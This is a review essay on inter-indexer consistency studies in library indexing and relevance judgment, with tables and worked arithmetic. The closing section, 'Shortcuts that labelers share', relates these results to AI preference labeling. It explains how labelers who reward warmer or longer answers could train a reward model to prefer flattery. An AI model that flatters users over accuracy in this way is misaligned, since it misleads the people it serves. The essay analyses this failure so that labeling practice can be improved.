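Leonard's *Inter-indexer consistency studies, 1954-1975* (1977) reviewed the first two decades of this research. Reich and Biever describe the results as widely divergent and attribute part of the spread to differing definitions of a match. According to Golub and colleagues, Karen Markey's 1984 review covered 57 studies with results from 4 to 84 percent, and only 18 found agreement above 50 percent. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva, reviewing research since 1960, give a narrower range of 10 to 60 percent, which covers most results but not Markey's extremes.

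The main studies of working records, with the earlier MEDLINE tests for comparison, give these figures:

| Study | Records compared | Sample | Agreement on Hooper's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, 1968 | MEDLARS, planned test | 16 articles | 46% |
| Leonard, 1975 | MEDLINE, planned test | 100 articles | 48% |
| Marcetich and Schuyler, 1981 | MEDLINE, without check tags | 50 articles | 39% manual, 43% computer |
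| Funk and Reid, 1983 | MEDLINE duplicates | 760 articles | 55% overall, 48% for main headings |
| Sievert and Andrews, 1991 | Information Science Abstracts duplicates | 71 articles | Nearly half complete matches, nearly half none |
| Leininger, 2000 | PsycINFO duplicates | 60 records | 49% overall |
| Middleton and Di'Orio, 1985 | Australian Education Index and two other databases | References found in both databases | About 12% and 10% (converted) |
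| Reich and Biever, 1991 | National Agricultural Library and CAB | 185 and 51 articles | About 14% and 29% (converted) |
| Tonta, 1991 | Library of Congress and British Library | 82 titles | 16% exact, 36% partial |

A single average of these results would mean very little. Funk and Reid's study could contribute 75, 55 or 48 percent, depending on whether the average used check tags, all headings or main headings. Tonta's could contribute 16 or 36 percent. Converting the results to Hooper's measure removes one source of confusion, but the studies still differ in exhaustivity, vocabulary and matching rules. A simple average would also give Lancaster's 16 articles as much weight as Funk and Reid's 760.

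In the table, overall agreement was about 50 percent for duplicates within MEDLINE and PsycINFO, but only 10 to 29 percent for exact matches between organizations, a gap too large for the formula alone to explain. Shared training, rules and quality control probably explain part of it. The rest could come from differences in the documents or the vocabularies. To find out how much, researchers had to give the same documents to indexers under controlled conditions.

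## Experiments on vocabularies and indexing aids

Researchers can test whether the vocabulary causes disagreement by keeping the documents the same and changing only the indexing aids. Vladimir Slamecka and J. Jacoby did this with chemical patents in the early 1960s.

The experiments began with a test of how far indexers agreed with almost no help. Three experienced indexers and three beginners indexed 75 patents without using look-up lists, consulting one another or having an editor revise their work. *Automatic Indexing*, a 1965 National Bureau of Standards survey, reports that on average 16.3 percent of the experienced indexers' terms matched, and 12.6 percent of the beginners'.

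Slamecka and Jacoby then introduced indexing aids. Slamecka's account, which NIST (the Bureau's present name) summarized, covers classification schedules, alphabetical lists and lists of associated terms. He distinguished prescriptive aids, which give the indexer one permitted term in place of several synonyms and show how specific the term may be, from suggestive aids, which point out related terms and leave the decision to the indexer. Prescriptive aids such as authority lists (lists of permitted terms) raised agreement from 8 or 9 percent to 33 percent. Thesauri and association lists lowered it. Slamecka and Jacoby's explanation was that these aids "enlarge the indexer's semantic freedom of term choice".

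Arthur Korotkin and Lawrence Oliver of General Electric found a similar benefit from a list in 1964. Five psychologists and five people from outside psychology each indexed 30 psychology abstracts, using three terms per abstract. Two weeks later they indexed the same abstracts with an alphabetical list of suggested terms. Agreement rose from 39 to 53 percent among the psychologists and from 36 to 54 percent among the others. Because everyone used exactly three terms, these scores are the same as averages on Rolling's measure. On average, two psychologists shared 1.2 of their three terms without the list and 1.6 with it.

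Everybody had the list in the second session, so some of the rise could have come from having seen the abstracts before. But practice alone seems unlikely to explain it, since practice gives people no obvious reason to choose the same words. The list only suggested terms, but it gave ten people a shared set to choose from, whereas each had previously invented their own.

### Definitions for novices

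Thesauri are meant to show indexers what each term means, mostly through its links to broader, narrower and related terms. Hudon (1998), in *A preliminary investigation of the usefulness of semantic relations*, noted that indexers who used thesauri still agreed little, and suggested that they could not easily tell what the terms meant. If that was the reason, adding definitions should increase agreement.

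*The Usefulness of Standardized Definitions in Thesauri*, another of her papers on the question, reports that her 25 indexers were novices with no specialist knowledge. They indexed 12 abstracts with one of three versions of a thesaurus. One version was standard, another added a definition to every term, and a third kept the definitions but dropped the links between terms.

Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva summarize Hudon's results. When she counted all the terms the novices chose, those with the added definitions agreed no more than those with the standard thesaurus, while those with definitions but no links agreed as much as the standard group or more. When she counted only each abstract's main term, the group with added definitions agreed more than the standard group on 7 of the 12 abstracts, and the group with definitions but no links did so on 8.

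Those two counts are weak evidence of a benefit. If the versions were equally good and each abstract were a coin toss, a given version would win at least 7 of 12 about 39 percent of the time, and at least 8 about 19 percent of the time. Removing the links did no harm, which is the more interesting result because thesaurus makers put much of their work into them.

### A plain list against two thesauri

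Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva compared three tools for indexing articles on library and information science. All three contained the same 1,436 permitted terms and redirected indexers from the same 1,019 unpermitted words to permitted ones. The plain list contained nothing else. The standard thesaurus added links between terms, and the augmented thesaurus added links and a scope note for every term.

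The entry for "access to information" shows how much the tools differed. In the plain list, it gives only the two terms it replaces, "accessibility" and "accessibility of information". In the standard thesaurus, it also lists three broader terms, three narrower ones (including "remote access") and five related ones, so an indexer who looks up one term sees eleven others that might fit. The augmented thesaurus adds a scope note, which defines access to information as the ease of getting into and using a service or facility. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva took their definitions from specialized dictionaries, and this one would apply to a building as well as a database.

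The 63 indexers were nine professionals and 54 students, 18 from each of three year groups. Six students from each year and three professionals used each tool, and everyone indexed the same three abstracts. None of the indexers had used the tools before. The scores below use Hooper's measure, with half credit for near matches.

| Indexers | Plain list | Standard thesaurus | Thesaurus with scope notes |
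|---|---|---|---|
| Second-year students | 29.5% | 29.6% | 25.9% |
| Fourth-year students | 39.5% | 23.7% | 34.1% |
| Fifth-year students | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.8% |
| All students | 34.2% | 26.5% | 31.9% |
| Professionals | 55.7% | 31.3% | 23.7% |

The plain list did best overall among the students and far better than either thesaurus among the professionals. Compared with the standard thesaurus, results with scope notes were five points higher among students but eight points lower among professionals.

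The professionals' figures are striking, but only three people used each tool. Three people make three pairs, so each figure averages nine comparisons, and one person with unusual habits affects six of them. The professionals also came from three different settings (public administration, communication and technological institutes), which may have given them different habits before the experiment.

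In a group of six, one person can change the average a good deal. Among the second-year students with the plain list, one student shared no terms with any of the other five on the first abstract. The group's average agreement on that abstract was 23 percent, but would have been 35 percent without that student. Most of the differences between tools in the table are smaller than this 12-point gap. Agreement also varied by abstract. Fourth-year students with the plain list agreed 59 percent on one abstract and 28 percent on another.

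Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva offer two explanations for the professionals' low score with scope notes. The professionals may have scored low because they did not know the tool, but they did not know the plain list either. The notes may also have led them to choose terms by the printed definition rather than by the ideas they already had. This second explanation is plausible if experienced indexers share a working sense of what common terms mean and a definition disturbs that sense without replacing it with something equally clear. Nine people are too few to establish this. It is safer to conclude that links and definitions did not bring the reliable improvement their makers would expect.

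### A tool for browsing several vocabularies

Helping Interdisciplinary Vocabulary Engineering (HIVE) is a system that lets indexers search several controlled vocabularies in one place and suggests terms for a document. *The HIVE Impact* (White, Willis and Greenberg, 2012) describes a test with 31 librarians, programmers and other information professionals recruited at HIVE workshops. The participants indexed material from Dryad, a repository of scientific data. In one task they made up their own keywords without aid. In the other they used HIVE to choose terms from a general list of subject headings, a thesaurus of place names and a biology thesaurus, and marked which of HIVE's suggestions were relevant.

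In *HIVEing* (2014), the same researchers report that terms chosen with HIVE were more consistent than free keywords, by 25 percent on Hooper's measure and 22 percent on Rolling's. The difference was statistically significant. Each participant did both tasks, so differences between people cannot explain the gain.

But HIVE gave participants controlled vocabularies, a tool for browsing them and machine suggestions all at once, and any of these could have raised agreement. *Indexer Efficiency*, a test plan for HIVE from the Metadata Research Center, outlines a comparison that would separate their effects. Indexers would use the vocabularies directly, then HIVE without suggestions, then HIVE with suggestions. Until someone runs that comparison, the result is best read as more evidence that indexers agree more when they choose from a common set of terms than when they invent their own. White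 and colleagues also found that participants could have trouble with ambiguous words and with choosing a vocabulary, so a tool that combines vocabularies can add choices as well as remove them.

### How a richer vocabulary adds choices

Suppose two indexers agree that a paper discusses a certain kind of plastic. Without a controlled vocabulary, each might use a trade name, a chemical name or an abbreviation. If they use a list that cross-references all of these to one permitted term, they will both choose that term.

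A thesaurus does this too, but its links show indexers other permitted terms that are nearly as good. In the thesaurus Surace (1970) describes in *The Displays of a Thesaurus*, ABS resins are a kind of acrylate copolymer, which is a kind of acrylic copolymer, which is a kind of acrylic resin, which is a kind of addition resin. All five terms apply to a paper on ABS resins. If two indexers each picked a level at random, they would match one time in five, and exact matching would give them no credit for choosing neighboring levels.

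The layout can make this worse. The usual alphabetical entry for "acrylic copolymers" lists "acrylic resins" and "addition resins" as broader terms without showing which of the two is broader. Surace points out that an indexer who doesn't know the hierarchy may choose a term that is too broad or too specific. She recommends an indented display that shows the order, though she argued from examples and did not test any indexers. Her display would still leave all five levels available. A rule such as MEDLINE's, which requires indexers to use the most specific heading, would leave only one acceptable answer.

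An older study suggests that people often disagree about how specific a term should be. In 1954 Oliver Lilley asked 340 students entering library school to write down the headings they would expect a catalog to use for books like each of six samples. They produced 373 different headings, about 62 per book, only five of which the Library of Congress had used. Of the other 368, 79 percent involved wrong terminology and 93 percent were at the wrong level of specificity, with about two-thirds of those too broad. The students had no list of headings to consult, so the results show how many decisions people have to make without a controlled vocabulary.

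Related terms add another kind of choice, as the agricultural indexers found with their near-synonyms for plants in cold weather.

### What the document is about, and which term to use

Two indexers can disagree because they find different topics in a document or because they express the same topic with different terms. An aid that standardizes wording mainly helps with the second problem, so its benefit depends on how much of the disagreement is about wording.

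Suppose two indexers use equal numbers of terms, each for a different topic. If they share a fraction $s$ of their topics, and use the same term for a fraction $q$ of the shared topics, then their agreement on Rolling's measure is

$$R = s \times q$$

One pair of indexers might share eight topics out of ten but use the same term for only four of them. Another pair might share five topics and also use the same term for four. Both pairs score 40 percent. A vocabulary that made them always use the same term for the same topic would raise the first pair's score to 80 percent but the second's only to 50.

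Most experiments record only the finished terms, so these pairs look the same in the results. If "remote access" appears in one indexer's list and not in another's, the second indexer may have thought the topic too minor, or may have covered it with "access to information". Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva acknowledge that they do not know how much of the inconsistency they found came from reading the abstracts, how much from converting topics into permitted terms, and how much from the vocabularies themselves. The two kinds of disagreement can also mix, because an indexer who notices "remote access" among the links in a thesaurus may decide that the article discusses it after all.

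Some studies partly separate disagreement about wording from other disagreement. Iivonen found that agreement differed clearly depending on whether she counted terms, concepts or broader aspects of the subject, which implies that a good part of the disagreement in her material was about wording. In 1962, Barbara Kyle had two indexers apply her own classification to 246 political science titles, and they agreed on 70 percent. She attributed 12 percentage points of the disagreement to inattention to the rules and 18 to difficulties with the system, such as writing the same symbols in a different order. The indexers saw only titles, which left less room to disagree about what a document covered.

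Dorothy Rodgers's work for General Electric suggests the opposite. She wanted to know which content people select from a document, whatever indexing system they use, so in 1961 she had people familiar with the subject pick keywords from 20 conference papers. Among the eight who finished, pairs agreed on average on 24 percent of the words that either person had chosen. For most papers, more than half of the words on the combined list had each been chosen by only one person. Some of this is still disagreement about wording, because authors often use several words for one topic, but her result makes it hard to believe that a better vocabulary could remove most disagreement.

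Slamecka and Jacoby's study of patent indexing suggests a way to reduce disagreement about topics. They required everyone to index the title and the claims, which set out what the inventor wants to protect, and left the rest of the patent to each indexer's judgment. The number of terms indexers assigned varied less in the required part. Telling indexers where to look seems to have made their work more alike, apart from any effect of a list of terms.

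The most direct approach is to have indexers report what they are thinking. David, Giroux and colleagues treated indexing as problem solving and collected three kinds of verbal reports from four experienced indexers. Researchers could combine such reports with an experiment on vocabularies by having indexers name a document's topics before they open the thesaurus. They could then measure agreement on the topics and on the terms separately.

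### A prediction for labelers

The experiments suggest that people who write rubrics or safety policies would reliably raise agreement by offering fewer and more distinct options, but not by lengthening definitions alone. The evidence on options is stronger. Authority lists and suggested terms brought large gains in agreement over free choice, and in working databases indexers agreed most on check tags and on terms from small vocabularies. The evidence on definitions comes from two small experiments with mixed results.

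A fair test has to correct for chance, because offering fewer options raises raw agreement even if labelers understand the task no better. Agreement should still rise after that correction if the developer merges or removes categories that people confuse. Merging two categories that nobody confuses would not help. A definition could still help if it removes a choice, as a shorter list does, for example by telling labelers which of two categories to use when a response fits both.

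## Experiments on expertise and on difficult documents

Researchers can also keep the vocabulary the same and change the people or the documents. When they change the people, expertise can mean knowledge of the subject, experience in indexing, or familiarity with a particular thesaurus and the house rules of the library that uses it. A heart surgeon knows the subject of a paper on heart valves but may never have indexed one, and a librarian who has indexed for twenty years may know nothing about heart valves. Either could be new to the thesaurus and the rules. Studies that simply compare experts with novices tend to change all three kinds of expertise at once.

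### Reading with a vocabulary in mind

Bertrand and Cellier (1995), in *Psychological approach to indexing*, came close to separating the three. They compared professionals who used the French subject-heading language Rameau for economics, professionals who used it for psychology, psychology professionals who used a different vocabulary, and novices who had never indexed. The test documents were eight university-level books on economics and psychology.

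*Expertise and strategies in scientific documents indexing* (Bertrand, 1994) describes how the groups' methods differed in what seems to be the same experiment. Professionals who knew Rameau looked for its terms as soon as they started analyzing a book. Beginners picked general terms that would get them into the vocabulary quickly, then searched from there. Professionals used to another vocabulary analyzed the books more deeply, with a type of user in mind. They chose more terms and had trouble converting their ideas into Rameau's terms.

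*Expertise and strategies for the identification of the main ideas* (Bertrand, 1996) describes a related experiment with twenty indexers and four books. Indexers who did not know the subject identified fewer concepts and relied on surface features of the text. Knowing the vocabulary also steered indexers toward concepts it could express.

These experiments measured how each person worked, not how much people agreed, but they suggest that indexers who read with the same vocabulary in mind may notice the same topics. In the formula $R = s \times q$, familiarity with a vocabulary would then raise both the share of topics that two indexers have in common ($s$) and the chance that they use the same term for a shared topic ($q$).

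Even so, people who know the same vocabulary and rules can produce very different lists. In *Indexing as problem solving*, David, Giroux and colleagues studied four experienced indexers who worked in the same environmental document center and used its thesaurus of about 900 terms every day. For a report on sites for aerated wastewater treatment ponds, one indexer chose 2 terms and another chose 17. Agreement on Rolling's measure was 45 percent for all terms and 66 percent for primary terms, or roughly 29 and 49 percent on Hooper's.

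The indexers disagreed because they gave the rules different priorities, not because they didn't know them. All four picked out the same list as the one that best followed the norms. The indexer who chose 2 terms wanted to keep the report out of searches where it did not belong, while the one who chose 17 was afraid of leaving something out. A third tried to make the terms form a sentence, and put "evaluation" first to help users tell the report from others on the same subject. Two colleagues thought that term was too general to come first.

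### What subject knowledge adds

The best evidence on subject knowledge comes from relevance judgments, in which a person decides whether a document answers a search request. This task is closer to preference and safety labeling than indexing is, because the judge doesn't have to learn a vocabulary or write a list of terms.

Saracevic (2008), in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*, reviews these studies. In 1967, Rees and Schultz had 153 people judge 16 documents for their relevance to three stages of a real research project on diabetes. Agreement within each group was as follows:

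| Judges | Number of people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Medical experts who did research | 14 | 58% |
| Medical experts who did not | 14 | 56% |
| Scientists | 29 | 55% |
| Medical residents | 25 | 51% |
| Medical students | 29 | 50% |
| Medical librarians who did searches | 21 | 44% |
| Medical librarians who did not | 21 | 40% |

Librarians with search experience agreed only four points more than those without it. Medical students, who presumably had less practice with the literature but more medical training, agreed more than either group of librarians.

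Cuadra and Katter published a less clear result the same year. They had 230 psychology students, final-year undergraduates and graduate students, rate nine journal abstracts against eight short statements of what a searcher needed. The correlations between judges at four levels of experience, from least to most, were .41, .41, .49 and .44. The most experienced students agreed with each other less than those one level below them did.

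The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Cuadra and Katter's judges were all studying psychology, whereas Rees and Schultz's ranged from librarians to medical researchers. Among the medically trained judges in the table, the spread is only eight points. The statistics also differ. If one judge always rates an abstract one point lower than another, their ratings correlate perfectly but never match. So if experts also become more alike in how strict they are, a correlation would miss that part of the gain in agreement. Saracevic concludes that people with more expertise are both more consistent and stricter, but warns that such generalizations are really hypotheses.

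### Librarians and library users

Saarti (1999), in *Kaunokirjallisuuden sisällönkuvailun aspektit*, compared library staff with patrons. In each of five Finnish public libraries, three staff members and three patrons summarized five novels and then indexed them with a Finnish thesaurus for fiction. Agreement averaged 19.9 percent among the staff and 12.4 percent among the patrons.

The patrons disagreed partly because they didn't know how to use a thesaurus. One 16-year-old gave a detective novel the terms for morning, day, evening and night, and added a word that indexers using the thesaurus were supposed to replace with another. Some patrons listed the author's name as a subject, which the librarians never did because their profession treats that as part of cataloging.

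The evidence on practice with fiction is weaker. Six of the 15 staff members had indexed novels before, and they agreed with one another 19.7 percent of the time, against 16.8 percent for the other nine. Saarti took this as a sign that experience helped. But the average for all 15 was 19.9 percent, higher than for either group alone, so pairs of one experienced and one inexperienced person must have agreed more, at about 22 percent. This makes it hard to believe that practice had taught the six a common way of indexing. Two librarians who each had about five years of practice indexed the detective novel, and one made four entries while the other made 29.

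### Repeating one's own judgment

Some of the disagreement between two people may come from each person's own inconsistency. Hurwitz (1969), in *A study of indexer consistency*, compared self-consistency with agreement between people, using indexers who assigned subject headings to books chapter by chapter. To measure self-consistency, Hurwitz had the same indexer redo some chapters four to six months later. To measure agreement between people, Hurwitz had a second indexer with similar background and experience index chapters that a colleague had already done.

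If memory doesn't affect their judgments, people should on average agree with others no more than they agree with themselves. Suppose a judge would call a document relevant 80 percent of the time. Two separate judgments by that person would match 68 percent of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$). A second judge with the same tendency would also match the first 68 percent of the time. If the second judge would instead call the document relevant only 20 percent of the time, the two would match 32 percent of the time. When people agree with themselves much more than with each other, the extra disagreement comes from lasting differences between them.

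The best-known figures on self-consistency come from an experiment in which 46 technical professionals decided which of 34 reports and patent disclosures were relevant to their own interests, then repeated the task a month later. Each of four groups saw the documents in a different form. Saracevic gives the agreement between the two rounds as 54 percent for full texts, 61 percent for abstracts, 63 percent for titles and 70 percent for citations. With only 11 or 12 people in each group, the differences between forms may be due to chance.

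Resnick and Savage (1964), who ran the experiment, nevertheless concluded in *The consistency of human judgments of relevance* that people judge relevance consistently. Whether 54 percent is high or low depends on what it is a percentage of. Suppose someone judges the 34 documents twice and marks 10 as relevant each time, with 7 the same. Dividing those 7 by the 13 documents marked at least once gives 54 percent. But the person also rejected 21 documents both times, so 28 of the 34 decisions, or 82 percent, were the same. If the published figures were calculated the first way, the judges were fairly consistent, but if they are shares of all decisions, 54 percent could be little better than guessing.

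Either way, the judges were not perfectly consistent with their own earlier judgments, even about their own interests, which nobody was better qualified to judge. Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin, in *Relatively Relevant*, treat it as established that people who judge documents for tests of search systems can contradict their own judgments.

### Novels, pictures and documents with several topics

Saarti's results can also be compared across the five novels. These were a detective story by Georges Simenon, a romance by Enni Mustonen about a single mother and a bank robbery, Arto Paasilinna's comic *The Year of the Hare*, Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*, and a modern literary novel by Anja Kauranen.

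| Novel | Staff | Patrons |
|---|---|---|
| Simenon | 23.5% | 16.2% |
| Mustonen | 24.0% | 12.2% |
| Paasilinna | 18.1% | 13.7% |
| Dostoevsky | 17.8% | 10.4% |
| Kauranen | 15.9% | 9.4% |

The gap between the easiest and hardest novels was about eight points for staff and seven for patrons, roughly the same as the average gap between staff and patrons. Patrons agreed on the Simenon about as much as staff did on the Kauranen. Both groups agreed least on the two serious novels. With five books, two unrelated rankings would have the same bottom two one time in ten, so this is only suggestive. Saarti's plausible explanation is that genre novels have clear plots and familiar parts, such as a murder, a detective and a town, whereas serious fiction requires more interpretation. Even the comic novel, in which a journalist leaves his old life and travels with a hare, required some interpretation.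 Some people indexed the hare, while others indexed the relationship with nature that it stands for.

Indexers also disagree about pictures. *Inter‐indexer consistency in graphic materials indexing at the National Library of Wales* (Vaughan Hughes and Rafferty, 2011) reports agreement ranging from 10.8 to 48.0 percent when indexers gave the same images subject terms from a controlled vocabulary. Agreement was similar for photographs and other images. The indexers averaged 3.8 terms per image, and agreement tended to rise with the number of terms, whereas studies usually find that it falls.

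One possible explanation is that these lists were too short to cover the obvious topics. Suppose a picture has five obvious topics and nothing else worth indexing. Two indexers who each choose two of the five at random will average 30 percent on Hooper's measure, while two who each choose four will average 68 percent. Agreement would start to fall only once the indexers ran out of obvious topics and began adding terms of their own. The Welsh study was small and confined to one institution, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

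Indexers have more opportunities to differ when a document has several topics. All four indexers of the report on aerated ponds used the terms for the ponds and for wastewater treatment, and three of the four used "evaluation" and "site". Most of their disagreement was about secondary topics.

Agreement on relevance also varies by topic. Saracevic describes a 1994 study in which Janes had 48 students and librarians judge documents that the original searchers had rated. Agreement with the searchers was 57 percent on one topic and 72 percent on the other. This 15-point gap is nearly as wide as the one between the librarians and the medical experts in Rees and Schultz's study.

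### Adding more indexers

If disagreement were only random error around a single correct list, a large enough group of indexers would reveal that list. Olson and Wolfram (2008), in *Syntagmatic relationships and indexing consistency on a larger scale*, looked for such a consensus by having 64 students on a library master's course each assign up to five terms to the same article. A few terms were popular and many were rare, although their frequencies did not strictly follow the power law common in other social data. The terms also formed clusters, mostly of words used together when discussing a subject, as "doctor" and "hospital" are, rather than of synonyms or broader and narrower terms. The clusters might reflect different readings of the article, but a study of one article indexed by non-experts can't establish that.

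Saarti's 30 participants produced a similar mixture. They used 632 different terms for the five novels, and most of these were each used by only one person. But each novel had a core of about 10 to 15 popular terms. For *The Year of the Hare* these included humor, nature, the hare, Finland and freedom. Saarti (2002), in *Consistency of subject indexing of novels by public library professionals and patrons*, proposes a method for turning many people's terms into a typical description of this kind.

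Zunde and Dexter concluded that the information gained from indexing by a group grows in a way analogous to several laws of diminishing returns, including Bradford's law of how articles on a subject scatter across journals. A few journals publish many of the articles, and finding each further batch of the same size takes several times as many journals. Similarly, if four indexers supplied a first batch of terms, a second might take 12 more indexers and a third another 36. A larger group would make the core of shared terms clearer, but it would also keep adding rare terms, and a vote could not show whether a rare term was a mistake or something only one reader had noticed.

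### Expert labelers and hard items

The first prediction for preference and safety labels is that expertise will raise agreement most where the experts share a rule book. Indexers agreed more within one database than across organizations, and Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva's professionals lost their lead over students when they used a thesaurus with scope notes. The pond indexers suggest that the rules also need an order of priority. Two doctors who judge a chatbot's medical answers may know the same medicine and still disagree if one prioritizes caution and the other prioritizes completeness.

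The second prediction is that part of the disagreement comes from the item itself and will remain no matter who judges it. Developers could test this by having separate groups of experts and non-experts label the same responses. If the responses that divide the non-experts also divide the experts, better-qualified labelers will not remove the disagreement. If the experts agree on those responses, and still agree when they judge them again, the non-experts probably lacked knowledge that training could supply.

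## Why consistent indexing can still be bad indexing

Researchers who look for ways to raise agreement usually assume that indexers who agree are indexing well. Spelled out, the reasoning is:

1. Each document has a correct set of index terms.
2. Good indexers find most of those terms.
3. Two good indexers will therefore mostly agree.
4. Indexers who mostly agree must therefore be good.

Consistent indexing isn't necessarily good indexing, because people can agree by making the same mistakes. Consistency might still be a reliable sign of quality, and a 1969 article examined whether it is.

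### Cooper's counterexample

In *Is interindexer consistency a hobgoblin?*, Cooper (1969) stated two hypotheses about how consistency relates to quality, then refuted both with a single counterexample. He concluded that measurements of consistency would reveal little about quality until someone derived equations linking the two. Zunde and Dexter proposed a new measure of consistency in the same journal issue.

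An invented example, not Cooper's own, shows how indexing can be consistent without being good. Suppose every paper in a medical collection has four topics worth indexing: a disease, a drug, an age group and a research method. Searchers look for each kind of topic equally often, and indexers can assign only two terms to each paper.

In one office, the indexers read only titles. Each title names the disease and contains a figure of speech, and every indexer turns both into index terms. Their agreement on Hooper's measure is 100 percent, but half the terms are wrong. Each paper covers four topics and only the disease is indexed correctly, so someone searching for one of the four has a 25 percent chance of finding the paper.

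In another office, the indexers read the papers and pick two of the four topics at random. Two indexers choose the same pair of topics one time in six, share one topic four times in six, and share nothing one time in six. Their average on Hooper's measure is

$$\frac{1}{6} \times 1 + \frac{4}{6} \times \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{6} \times 0 = \frac{7}{18}$$

or 39 percent. Yet all their terms are right, and a searcher has a 50 percent chance of finding the paper, twice as high as in the office that agrees perfectly.

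Now suppose the manager of the second office tells everyone to index the disease and the drug. Agreement rises from 39 to 100 percent, but the average chance of finding a paper stays at 50 percent. Searches for diseases and drugs now always succeed, while searches for age groups and methods always fail. Someone who wanted just a few papers that used a certain method was better off before.

Real catalogs are less extreme, and Medelyan cites several studies, including Leonard's, that link higher consistency to more efficient searching. But the example shows why that link can fail. Soergel concluded in *Indexing and retrieval performance* that whether a search succeeds depends mainly on how well the indexing matches that query's requirements, and two indexers can agree completely without considering any query.

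### Agreeing on the title

*Consistency in Knowledge Organization* (Hjørland, 2006) points out that indexers who rely too much on titles tend to produce consistent but bad indexing. They all see the same few words, so they choose similar terms and miss whatever the title leaves out.

Software that indexes from titles and abstracts can have the same problem. In *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts*, Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues (2025) examined records that the National Library of Medicine's program had indexed in early 2023. Two librarians listed the main concepts of each record before they saw the program's headings. Of the 711 records they assessed, 307 (43.2 percent) had no heading at all for a significant concept. The program also added some wrong headings. It gave a paper on chronic urticaria (hives) the heading for copper, probably because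 the paper abbreviated the disease as CU, which is also copper's chemical symbol. It gave a paper about cauliflower-shaped genital warts the heading for the cabbage family.

This program followed fixed rules, so if the library had run it twice on the same records, it would presumably have made the same mistakes both times and been perfectly self-consistent. Hjørland notes in his ISKO encyclopedia article on indexing that people sometimes mistake such consistency for objectivity. The library replaced the program in 2024. The study did not test whether human indexers would have done better.

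Indexers who read every word can also agree in ways that don't help searchers. Bates (1996) argues in *Human, Database, and Domain Factors in Content Indexing and Access* that a single day of work or training gives indexers more knowledge of indexing problems than even a highly educated searcher has. Over the years, indexers work out fine distinctions between terms and write rules to settle doubtful cases. The rules for applying the Library of Congress Subject Headings fill two volumes. Searchers seldom see such rules and often type the first words that come to mind. Better training could therefore make indexers agree more while making the terms they choose less like the ones searchers use.

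### When consistency can stand in for quality

In 1981 Rolling, who gave his name to one of the two standard measures, defined quality as how accurately the terms represent a document's content, and effectiveness as whether searchers retrieve the document whenever it is relevant to a query. He showed that consistency, quality and effectiveness don't necessarily rise in proportion. According to Golub and colleagues, he still suggested using consistency to judge the quality of working databases that have no reference set of correct terms.

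Inferring accuracy from agreement is reasonable if indexers make their mistakes independently. If two equally accurate people do better than guessing on yes-or-no decisions, their agreement rises with their accuracy. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so agreement of 73 percent would mean that each is right about 84 percent of the time. When mistakes have a common cause, such as a misleading title, this calculation overstates accuracy.

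Golub and colleagues report that Soergel defended a weaker link, in which high consistency is necessary for high correctness but doesn't guarantee it. Correctness in his sense has two parts, according to Medelyan. Completeness is the share of all the correct terms that an indexer assigned, and purity is the share of all the unsuitable terms that the indexer rejected. The indexers who picked two topics at random agreed only 39 percent of the time, even though all their terms were correct. They don't contradict Soergel's view, because they had perfect purity but only 50 percent completeness. Indexers who scored 100 percent on both would produce identical lists.

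A high purity score is easy to get when the vocabulary is large. If the title readers had used MeSH, which has 27,455 headings, they would have rejected 27,450 of the 27,451 unsuitable ones for each paper, for a purity of 99.996 percent, even though half of their terms were wrong. More fundamentally, Medelyan points out that neither measure can be used without rules that determine which terms are correct.

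Svenonius and McGarry argued in 1993 that such rules can settle most cases. According to Hjørland, they hypothesized that assigning a Library of Congress subject heading has a clear right and wrong at least 80 percent of the time. After studying 100 books, they concluded that objectivity is possible and recommended better links between headings, more scope notes and better training for catalogers.

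Tonta found only 16 percent exact agreement between two national libraries using these headings. Most headings could still be clearly acceptable or clearly wrong, because indexers accept many terms that they would not have chosen themselves. The advice to add scope notes looks less promising now that later experiments have had mixed results.

Amar-Zifkin and colleagues acknowledge the argument that no document has a single correct set of terms, but they think it is reasonable to require indexing to cover the essential topics. In a trial with ten records, their librarians generally identified similar main concepts for clinical papers but struggled with subjects such as genetics, zoology and civil engineering. Judges can probably spot errors most easily in a field they know.

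### Indexing for a purpose

Hjørland objects to the idea that each document has one correct set of terms. He thinks research on consistency has assumed that such a set exists and that most indexers come close to it, which would make the majority more trustworthy than the outliers. In *Subject (of documents)*, he imagines a feminist library that buys a book about Napoleon. The library presumably wants the book for what it reveals about women at the time, and its users need headings that reflect this. A historical library might index the same book differently. If both libraries used identical headings, they would agree perfectly, but the headings would serve the readers of at least one library poorly.

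*Indexing theory* (Hjørland, 2010) recounts a similar case at the Royal Library in Copenhagen. Subject specialists there looked at each new book and indexed it for their own discipline if they thought it mattered to that discipline. In about 1972 a staff member, Nynne Koch, began collecting the catalog cards of books she considered important to a new field, which she called feminology. Her initiative grew into KVINFO, an independent library and research center. A consistency study would have counted her new way of indexing other disciplines' books as disagreement.

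Hjørland argues that the goal of the library or database sets the standard, rather than the indexer's personal interests, so consistency makes sense among indexers who work under the same policy. This brings him closer to Svenonius and McGarry than it first appears, because many headings may well be clearly right or wrong once a library has settled what its indexing is for.

Svenonius and McGarry's remedies treat disagreement as something that clearer tools and training can fix, but Hjørland suspects that competent indexers disagree mostly because they hold different theories of their subject. He mentions a group of about a dozen experienced psychoanalysts who each indexed the same passage of Freud and found their failure to agree humbling. But he concedes that hardly anyone has studied why indexers disagree, so his explanation is a conjecture.

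### Shortcuts that labelers share

For preference labelers, the counterpart of a title is anything they can see at a glance. Checking a fact may take several minutes, but labelers can see immediately that one response is longer or more confident. They can respond to flattery just as quickly. Suppose a user writes that antibiotics cured their cold. One response congratulates the user on acting quickly, and the other explains that viruses cause colds and antibiotics don't affect viruses. If labelers tend to reward the warmer response, they will agree with one another and train the reward model to prefer flattery.

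The arithmetic for preference labelers is the same as for the two offices. Suppose exactly one response in each pair is accurate, and it is the longer one 60 percent of the time. Labelers who always pick the longer response agree on every pair and are right 60 percent of the time. If labelers instead check the facts, and each is independently right 84 percent of the time, any two of them agree on only about 73 percent of pairs. A majority vote of five fact-checkers is right about 97 percent of the time, while a vote of five labelers who pick the longer response is still right only 60 percent of the time, because they all make the same mistakes.

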